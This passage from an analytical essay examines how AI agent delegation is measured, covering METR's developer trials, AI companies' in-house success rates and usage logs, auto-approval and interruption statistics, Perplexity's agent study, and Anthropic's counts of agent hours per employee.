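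Checking the models' work also uses up much of the apparent saving. OpenAI estimated that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but that estimate counts only computing time and API charges. The advantage became modest once OpenAI included the time and cost of having an expert review each answer and redo the bad ones.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, automatic tests often replace expert review, and METR has studied how much they miss. In 2025 METR ran an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code the way a project's maintainers would before adding it, and judged none of it ready to use as it stood. The code that passed every test still needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, about a third of the time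 a person would take to do a typical task from scratch. The agent tended to write too few tests of its own, explain its changes poorly and ignore the project's formatting rules.

Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and the model is now old, but a larger exercise had a similar result. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), they rejected about half, citing code quality and broken conventions. This result is somewhat harsh on the agents, which had only one attempt. Maintainers also reject many human contributions at first, and the contributors then fix the problems and resubmit.

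Giving an hour-long task to an agent still saves time even if the work needs 26 minutes of repair, provided the reviewer finds the faults quickly. But a benchmark can count a task as complete when someone still has a third of it to do, which affects any estimate of hours saved that is based on a pass rate.

### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves people time is to let them use it on some tasks and not on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

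The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers saved no time on two-hour tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour suggested they might save some. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and cleaning up the rest. They also knew their projects well enough to work fast alone, which made them hard to help. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about beginners or people starting on unfamiliar code. It is also mostly evidence about working alongside an assistant, since few of the developers handed over a whole task and did something else in the meantime.

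The gap between the measured result and the developers' own estimates may be the more lasting finding, because it is a reason to be cautious about any indicator that relies on asking people how much time AI has saved them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the results, linked from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks developers probably benefited more from AI than a year earlier, but considers the data too weak to say how much more.

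By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have to do half their tasks by hand, and the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit. Time was also hard to measure, because a developer with several agents running can work on something else while waiting, which makes it unclear how many minutes belong to each task.

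METR decided to change the study design and has been experimenting with automated analysis of records from coding agents. Random assignment worked best when few people depended on agents, but that was also when there was the least delegation to measure. The refusals are a sign of how much developers had come to rely on AI, though the first trial is a reason not to treat them as proof that AI saved time.

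### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build agents can watch them at work without setting up a trial. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI's September 2026 report, describes using an AI classifier to estimate, from the record of each session between a researcher and a coding agent, how long the task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes cases with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

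The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts successes achieved without any intervention. The rates in the first two rows below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough estimates made by drawing METR's curve through the middle of each band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
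|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

In the essay mentioned in the previous section, Naam emphasizes how much figures like these differ from the benchmarks. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, into time horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, he gets a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. This implies in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

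The 12-minute figure for OpenAI is plausible, since the rough calculation gives a similar 16 minutes. That calculation fits a curve to only two bands, and changing one rate by a single percentage point can move the 80% horizon by several minutes. The calculation also supports Naam's point that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks.

The figure for Google is based on Naam's reading of the company's model card. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is at least consistent with a low figure. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated.

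The benchmark side of the comparison is less reliable. The horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success was converted from other tests, and METR's own November measurements reached 27 hours only at 50% success. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than 133 and 177 because they use the same model on both sides.

Even those ratios compare different things, because METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, whereas a company's estimate is presumably for an employee who knows it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR gave a few of its own programming jobs to both kinds of people, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's figures. Familiarity with the project could explain that entire gap, though the evidence comes from only a handful of jobs.

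At 80% there is another problem, which is that some real requests can't succeed. The researcher loses interest, the data turn out not to exist, or the idea was wrong. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but an employer can't remove them from the working day. Suppose 15% of requests fail for reasons like these, so that the overall success rate is

$$p_{\text{work}} = 0.85\,p_{\text{test}}$$

If about 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. For the model in the earlier illustration, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would fall by a third, to 18 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall from 5.4 hours to 1.1. That is a fivefold drop with no change in the agent's ability. Naam answers an objection about impossible tasks in his essay, but any comparison at 80% remains very sensitive to them.

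OpenAI's rule on interventions also lowers the measured success rate, because it counts a task as a failure even if a researcher stopped the agent only to ask for a different chart. Human researchers ask each other questions all day without this being counted as failure. If half of the long tasks that agents completed successfully in October needed some help, the 35% success rate without help would correspond to about 70% with help allowed.

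Other features of the method make the agents look more capable than they are. Researchers choose what to delegate and can avoid jobs that agents do badly, and the sessions OpenAI drops as unclear may include many failures. Researchers' choice of tasks also changes over time, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better delegation could explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. The rise could equally understate progress if researchers now give agents harder work within the same band.

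Naam is right that a manager shouldn't expect an agent to complete a day's work reliably just because a benchmark gives it a one-day horizon. But his ratios don't show that the benchmarks are wrong by a factor of 33, because much of the gap probably comes from differences in what people count as an hour's work or a success. OpenAI's September report announced that it had built an automated "research intern" capable of well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if the long successes are on well-defined tasks under human direction, which is how OpenAI phrased the goal.

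### Which kinds of work carry over

Success rates also differ widely between jobs, which the average does not show. EconoTimes reports that between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is probably because a monitoring agent watches for familiar faults and an engineer can quickly confirm an alarm, while new serving code has to fit a large existing system and may fail only under heavy use.

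Test scores carry over best to work like the monitoring job, where the request contains most of what the agent needs and mistakes are easy to see. In its original study, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether an error is irreversible and whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy ones. A benchmark can therefore show whether agents are getting better at messy work while overstating how well they do it.

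Missing context is probably the largest part of the difference in level between test and real-world performance, given how much slower METR's outside contractors were than its staff. It is also the part employers can most easily change. If a firm lets its agents search old email, design documents and records of past decisions, they could immediately become much more useful, even with the same model and benchmark score. Delegation could then rise sharply without an earlier change in test scores.

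Checking is harder to fix. The pass rate in METR's small study didn't reflect the 26 minutes of repairs, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees were still complaining about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement in November 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Kwa noted that the remaining ones will probably take longer to fix.

Accountability is the condition with the least evidence. An accountant who signs off on accounts can lose the right to practise, and a freelancer who delivers a bad animation has to redo it or give up the fee. An agent faces neither penalty, so someone at the firm has to answer for its work and will want to check it first. None of these tests measures how much delegation this prevents. Driving gives one hint, since a driver is liable for what the car does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that Tesla's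 self-driving software was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, while horizons on software tasks were doubling several times faster. Driving differs from office work in too many other ways to attribute the slower improvement to liability alone.

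## Usage records from AI providers

Tests on real work don't measure whether customers decide to hand that work to an AI. AI providers can observe this decision because they process the requests to their models. Their logs record what people asked for, how long an agent ran and whether anyone stopped it, so the logs come closer to measuring delegation than a benchmark can. But outsiders see only the statistics that providers choose to publish, and a model produces many of those by reading customers' conversations.

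### How private conversations become statistics

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the method. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations and write a fixed list of questions, and Claude answers every question about every conversation. If the answers are numbers or multiple choice, the system counts them. For open-ended questions, such as what task the user is working on, software groups similar answers into clusters and Claude writes a description of each. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the totals and descriptions. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do.

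Short samples can mislead because usage varies over the week and the year. Early editions of the Index each used a single week of data. Anthropic's June 2026 edition switched to continuous sampling and found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common just before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May.

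An occupation's measured share of agent use also depends on whether researchers sample sessions or individual tool calls. If ten coding sessions make 100 tool calls each and 90 customer-service sessions make five each, coding is 10% of the sessions but 69% of the calls. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls for its study of agent autonomy and acknowledges that this over-represents work with many steps. Its finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls therefore doesn't mean that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sessions.

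Classification introduces other errors. If Claude is required to answer a question about a conversation, it does so even when the conversation contains hardly any evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude infers that someone asking for book recommendations dislikes running. Anthropic withdrew the results for one question from a study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

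Mistakes do most damage to rare categories. If a share $p$ of actions really is irreversible, and the classifier catches a share $s$ of those but wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the published figure is

$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Anthropic's figure for irreversible actions is 0.8%. If Claude wrongly flagged one reversible action in 200, false alarms would account for about 0.5 of those 0.8 percentage points. A new classifier also has a different $s$ and $f$, so an apparent trend can come entirely from changing classifiers.

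Matching conversations to occupations identifies the task but not the user's occupation. If a manager asks Claude to write a script, the Index records the conversation as programming. Anthropic linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were 4% of sessions.

The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also hides rare uses. Any new kind of delegation is rare at first, so this rule delays its appearance in the statistics. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies.

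### How long agents run, and who stops them

For its autonomy study, published in February 2026, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so the increase was limited to a very small number of long turns, and these became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

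More experienced users approved fewer steps themselves. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Anthropic suggests that trust builds gradually, and that some users are just changing a default they don't like.

Selection probably also explains part of the increase. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. The 20% figure also includes people who tried the product and never became regular users.

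Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Beginners who approve every action can refuse one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users were still supervising, even though their approvals alone would suggest they had stopped.

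The study also covered nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API. Of these, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude's labels sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but were nearly always right when they reported none, according to Anthropic's checks. If one in ten of the labels reporting involvement were wrong, the true figure would be about 66%. The share of calls with apparent human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

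Some of this activity may not have been real work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

### Do users hold the models back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them. If so, delegation could rise quickly without any improvement in the models, and forecasters could not predict the rise from benchmark scores.

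Part of the case is a comparison with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the whole gap could come from timing turns by how long the agent runs instead of how long a person would take. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

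Anthropic also notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. But its chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users wouldn't all change their habits on release day.

Data from outside the AI providers look less smooth. The engineering-analytics company Jellyfish collects Claude Code records from its customers. Its report *AI Agent Autonomy* found that the 99.9th percentile turn held steady at 70 to 100 minutes on Claude Opus 4.6. On Opus 4.7 it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The temporary rise looks like people testing what a new model can do, and it suggests that releases affect how long users let agents run, at least for a while. A long run can also involve little work and few decisions. In a small sample of very long runs that Jellyfish examined, one agent had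 been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another was checking a scheduled job every ten minutes and producing nothing.

Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, and Opus 4.5 came out in November. If better models caused both changes, delegation was keeping up with the models' capability and may have left little of it unused.

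Short turns aren't evidence that users are holding back, either. Many requests are small, and someone who wants one line of code changed has no use for a five-hour run. When mistakes would have serious consequences, it can also be sensible to check after ten minutes, even if the model could have continued for an hour. Anthropic could get more convincing evidence from an experiment that encourages a random group of users to let Claude run longer before they check on it, then compares how much usable work they get with what everyone else gets.

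### When delegation rises and the average falls

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests this as one reason the longest turns became shorter. Growth that fast can reverse the direction of an average. Suppose a product starts with equal numbers of experienced and new users, each running one session a day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
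| Veterans | 100 users, 40% of sessions auto-approved | 100 users, 44% |
| Newcomers | 100 users, 20% | 300 users, 22% |
| Everyone | 200 users, 30% | 400 users, 27.5% |

Both groups now use auto-approval more, and the number of auto-approved sessions has risen from 60 a day to 110. But the overall share of sessions that are auto-approved has fallen from 30% to 27.5%, because newcomers, who use auto-approval less, have grown from half of users to three quarters.

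With $w$ for each group's share of users and $r$ for its auto-approval rate, the change in the average splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar r = \sum_i w_i^{\text{old}}\,(r_i^{\text{new}} - r_i^{\text{old}}) + \sum_i (w_i^{\text{new}} - w_i^{\text{old}})\,r_i^{\text{new}}$$

The change in behaviour adds 3 percentage points, and the composition effect takes away 5.5.

Percentiles have the same weakness. If the number of turns doubles and all the extra ones are short, the turn that used to be at the 99.9th percentile is now at the 99.95th. The published 99.9th-percentile figure falls even though the long turns are as long as before. The bias can also go the other way, since people who dislike an agent stop using it and drop out of the data, which makes the average user look more trusting. Following a fixed group of users from the month they signed up would remove the effect of new arrivals,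 but the provider would also have to report how many had left.

### The Economic Index and its 77%

Claude sorts the conversations in the Economic Index into five patterns of use. Anthropic counts two of them, directive and feedback loop, as automation. In the directive pattern, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user asks for something and follows up with small corrections. The other three, task iteration, validation and learning, count as augmentation.

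Anthropic's September 2025 report classed 77% of API use as automation, a label that describes how a person or program passes work to the model, not whether anyone supervises it. The autonomy study later found a human apparently in the loop for 73% of API tool calls. The figures can both be right because they measure different things. They also use different units, since the report classified exchanges and the study classified single tool calls.

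In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that automated use still dominated API traffic, while augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. Its March 2026 report said that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply". This looks as if businesses had started taking work back from AI.

Anthropic doesn't name a single cause, but the mix of traffic had changed a lot. Coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which reaches the models through the API and by then made up a large share of the sample. People usually go back and forth with Claude Code, whereas a company's customer-service program may send requests with nobody present. Claude Code also splits a job into many API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks, so one coding job can count many times.

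A migration like this can lower the automated share of tasks on both platforms while raising the combined share. Suppose the API handles 1,000 tasks, of which 77% are automated, and Claude.ai handles 2,000, of which 45% are. Then 500 coding tasks move from Claude.ai to the API, and the automated share of those tasks rises from 50% to 60%. The API's share falls to 71% and Claude.ai's to 43%, but the combined share rises from 56% to 57%. The report is consistent with this explanation, since it describes coding as moving into more automated workflows and finds slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai.

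Narrower counts are sometimes easier to interpret. Over the three months to February 2026, the share of API traffic at least doubled both for sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, and for monitoring markets and proposing trades. These uses are small, but they could be early signs of delegation outside software.

The March report also contradicted Anthropic's earlier suggestion that sophisticated users would automate more. People who had joined at least six months earlier iterated with Claude more and gave it fewer directive requests. This result and the finding that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps can both be true, because a person can discuss at length what to do and then leave the agent alone to do it.

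Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports that explanation. The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled who made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users who knew more about the task tended to delegate larger pieces of it. A typical prompt led to about five actions by Claude in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'.

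Anthropic could check some of these labels against automatic records. The records showed changes to code in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. Success was harder to verify. The classifier treats a user's explicit confirmation as evidence of success, and managers had the highest rate of verified success. Anthropic suspects this is partly because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

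The June 2026 edition rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from one to five. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the difference arose because people make different things with each product, and the rest remained when Anthropic compared the same kinds of output. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

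Claude Code users also choose the most capable models more often, but that wasn't the main reason for the higher autonomy scores. Among sessions that all used Sonnet, a mid-range model, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product therefore seems to matter more than the model. This is better evidence of an overhang than the length of turns, because it shows the same model working with more autonomy in one setting than in another. It isn't conclusive because people who choose Claude Code may be better at giving instructions, and the classifier may rate a transcript full of tool calls as more autonomous.

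The June results also can't be combined with those of the earlier autonomy study to show a trend, because that study scored API tool calls on a different scale, from one to ten.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Perplexity

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts.

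Codex's share of usage depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Measured in tokens, Codex produced 26.8% of the text that the average engineer at a customer firm received from OpenAI's products, but 88.3% of the text that all of those engineers received in total. The lower figure gives equal weight to every engineer, including the many who don't use Codex, while the higher one mostly reflects heavy users. Codex use is also only a rough proxy for agent use. In one week of June, about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, while 22% of ChatGPT turns used one.

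Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. That is a striking increase, but a measure of this form also rises when people simply send more requests. If each request has a probability $q$ of receiving the eight-hour label, the chance that a user who sends $n$ of them appears in the count is

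$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.2%, someone who sends ten requests a month has a 2% chance, and someone who sends 150 equally hard requests has a 26% chance. Usage per person would have had to grow fifteenfold to account for the whole increase, so harder requests probably explain much of it. But the classifier's mistakes would also add up as requests increase.

OpenAI tested that classifier on 1,000 programming puzzles from the competition website Codeforces. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The classifier can evidently distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise a full day's work. The usage sample was also small, at 0.1% of individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data. In addition, a request for a day's work doesn't mean that Codex completed it.

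Usage also varies widely among large customers. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the heaviest-using tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as a typical firm, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI reselects the top tenth each month, so the increase doesn't show that the same firms kept pulling ahead. But totals across all customers increasingly reflect what a minority of firms do.

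Perplexity, an AI search company, has the most careful comparison of an agent with a simpler product. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions in which the same user sent almost the same opening request to both Perplexity Search, which answers questions, and Computer, which is an agent. In 10,000 such pairs, Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Matching the requests largely corrects for people giving harder tasks to agents, but it leaves out the many Computer requests that nobody would send to a search tool.

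The study's estimate of time saved depends more on assumptions. It puts completion time at 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer, a reduction of 87%. Nobody timed a person doing the work, so the 269 minutes is calculated by assuming that a Search user does every remaining step by hand and that each step takes a standard time. The 36 minutes is the agent's 26 minutes plus ten minutes of human oversight, which Yang describes as an assumption in an article of the same name. Computer probably does save time on these tasks, since oversight would have to take 24 times as long to cancel the saving, but the 87% is a rough estimate.

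Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Yang takes this to mean that people largely trust the agent to finish, but they may also have stopped few sessions because they weren't watching. Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to ask for approval, and each pause gave the user another chance to change course. Anthropic interprets frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. A low count could therefore indicate trust or inattention, and a provider can't tell which without knowing whether anyone was watching.

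PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that it compares only the company's own products. The article also criticises the study's measure of quality, which is whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction, so a user who accepts a polished but wrong report counts as satisfied.

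### What the logs leave out

A provider's records cover only its own customers. If a firm moves its coding from Claude to Codex, delegation appears to fall in Anthropic's records and rise in OpenAI's, though the firm is delegating as much as before. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) avoids this problem by studying 177,000 public tools that work with agents built on different companies' models. A tool shows what someone wants agents to do, possibly before many people have delegated that work, but it doesn't show how much work agents do with it.

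The logs also miss any checking or rewriting after the agent finishes, so they can make work look less supervised than it is. They can miss the least supervised work too. Anthropic's turn times and its expertise study cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says the use it excluded is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues likewise leave out batch scripts when they measure how long Codex runs. If a firm switches from typing requests to scheduling an agent to run every night, the agent's work may disappear from these statistics as it becomes more autonomous.

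Companies that sell agents have an interest in showing that customers trust them. They choose which figures to publish, and runs of 45 minutes make a more impressive headline than a median of 45 seconds. They also control the default settings, which affect figures such as the auto-approval rate. Still, the company that reported these figures published the median, the decline after mid-January and its failed prediction about experienced users, which a company interested only in promotion would probably have left out.

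Anthropic calls its measures a "leading indicator of AI's potential economic impacts", and OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* uses the same term for research on the company's own staff. Usage records can't lead delegation by much, because they mostly capture it as it happens, and reports usually appear a month or two after the data. Testing whether they lead hiring or output would require a series with stable definitions that covers several changes in the job market, but Anthropic has changed the Economic Index's samples and measures within its first two years.

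Outside researchers have begun to get some access to usage records. In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford write questions for Claude to answer about a set of conversations, with about 250,000 conversations for each group. Anthropic chose METR's conversations from either side of a model release so that METR could compare how people used Claude Code before and after. The researchers could publish unfavourable findings, but Anthropic ran the analysis and they never saw a conversation. The pilot covered only consumer accounts, not Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it can't be used to check the figures on how businesses delegate work.

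## AI companies' measurements of their own agents

An AI company can seldom tell from its logs what happens to a customer's output or payroll. It has both agent records and personnel files for its own staff. They are also among the heaviest users of agents and often get a model before customers do, so their habits may show what other firms will do later.

The idea is older than AI. In the 1980s Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, used the term *lead users* for customers who have a need months or years before most of the market and gain a lot from meeting it. They are a good guide if the thing that made them early will reach everyone else. A hospital that buys a scanner first because it is rich shows what others will do once the price falls. One that buys it to treat a rare disease doesn't. For delegation $d$, the claim can be written as

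$$d_{\text{others}}(t) = k\, d_{\text{early}}(t - L)$$

where $L$ is how far the others are behind and $k$ is the fraction of the early adopters' level that they eventually reach. An early adopter is a good leading indicator if $k$ is close to 1 and $L$ is fairly steady.

### How Anthropic counts an agent hour

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) say they think their own company, Anthropic, "could be a leading indicator" for hiring and labour demand across the economy. Their main figure is that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

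Anthropic studied changes in its own employment using employment records, AI usage logs, output measures for several jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' score cards and 17 interviews, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean. Anthropic published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

According to Park, agent hours cover interactive sessions that an employee started, with the time of any sub-agents added up. They include the time a model spends generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. Human hours are just the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. If employees work 50 hours a week, the ratio of agent to human hours falls from 6 to 4.8.

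This definition leaves unclear whether shorter waits count, which could greatly affect the figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. If waiting made up the same share of the counted hours, agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. The count probably overstates activity by less than this, since leaving out long waits removes much of the idle time, and it may not overstate activity at all.

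The date when agents overtook people also depends on how agents are counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it in March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which retells a Guardian story, puts it in May. A Chinese account, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, may explain the difference. The March total included agents that run on their own, whereas the six-to-one ratio covers only those that employees direct. Directed agents alone may have passed human hours in May. Including the agents that run on their own would make the August ratio higher.

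Agent hours also change for reasons unrelated to how much work gets done. If an engineer's agent starts nine sub-agents and all ten run for an hour, that counts as ten agent hours, even if nine of them were trying ideas that the engineer throws away. If Anthropic releases a model that works twice as fast, the same job takes half as many agent hours, and delegation appears to have fallen.

On a similar measure, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, points out that a machine can run for 24 hours while a person works eight, which alone gives a ratio of three. His objection mainly applies to reading the ratio as a threefold gain in productivity, because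 an agent that runs useful experiments all night is still doing delegated work. At Anthropic, the ratio for the research organisation alone was 19. The gap is weak evidence of which company delegates more unless both treat sub-agents and waiting in the same way.

### What the waiting means

Wilmers and colleagues conclude from the agents' idle time that human attention is now the bottleneck. That may be right, but idle agents aren't paid wages. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Someone who leaves four finished sessions open while reading a fifth adds a lot of waiting time without necessarily losing anything.

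A person's presence in a session is weak evidence that anyone has looked closely at the agent's work. The amount of text the agent writes is better evidence. Wilmers and colleagues converted each department's weekly agent output into reading time, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers can't be reading most of what their agents write, even in sessions that Anthropic counts as interactive. Some of that text needs no reader, such as intermediate steps or code that automatic tests will check.

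The share of employees' sessions spent on what the study calls meta-work, such as writing plans for other agents or building dashboards to watch them, also rose from 10% to 22%. A classifier estimated this from 2,000 one-line session summaries. Bot Mutiny reported the result as 22% of employees' time, but the figure is a share of sessions, which can vary in length.

### More code, and perhaps more work

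Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, and it can contain anything from one corrected typo to a month's work. An agent that saves after every small step will make more commits than a person who saves once a day, even if both write the same amount of code.

The company also tripled in size within a year, and its revenue soared, so many things besides agents might have changed output. To separate them, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. They dated adoption from the first month in which someone used at least five agent sessions. The comparison has the form

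$$y_{it} = a_i + m_t + \beta D_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is how much code person $i$ adds in month $t$, $a_i$ is that person's usual level, $m_t$ is whatever changed for everyone that month, and $D_{it}$ becomes 1 once the person has adopted. The remaining term is noise. Suppose adopters go from 20 units of code a month to 50 while the others go from 20 to 30. The first 10 units of the increase happened to everybody, and the method credits agents with the other 20.

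The adopters added much more code, but nobody randomly assigned the month they started, as the study acknowledges. An engineer might begin using agents because he has a large new project, and he would have written more code that month anyway. The five-session threshold makes this problem worse, since engineers are most likely to reach it in a month when they program a lot. The engineers who still hadn't adopted agents are also an odd comparison group, given that one employee described "eternal pressure" at the company to "use Claude for everything". Some of them may have jobs that involve little programming.

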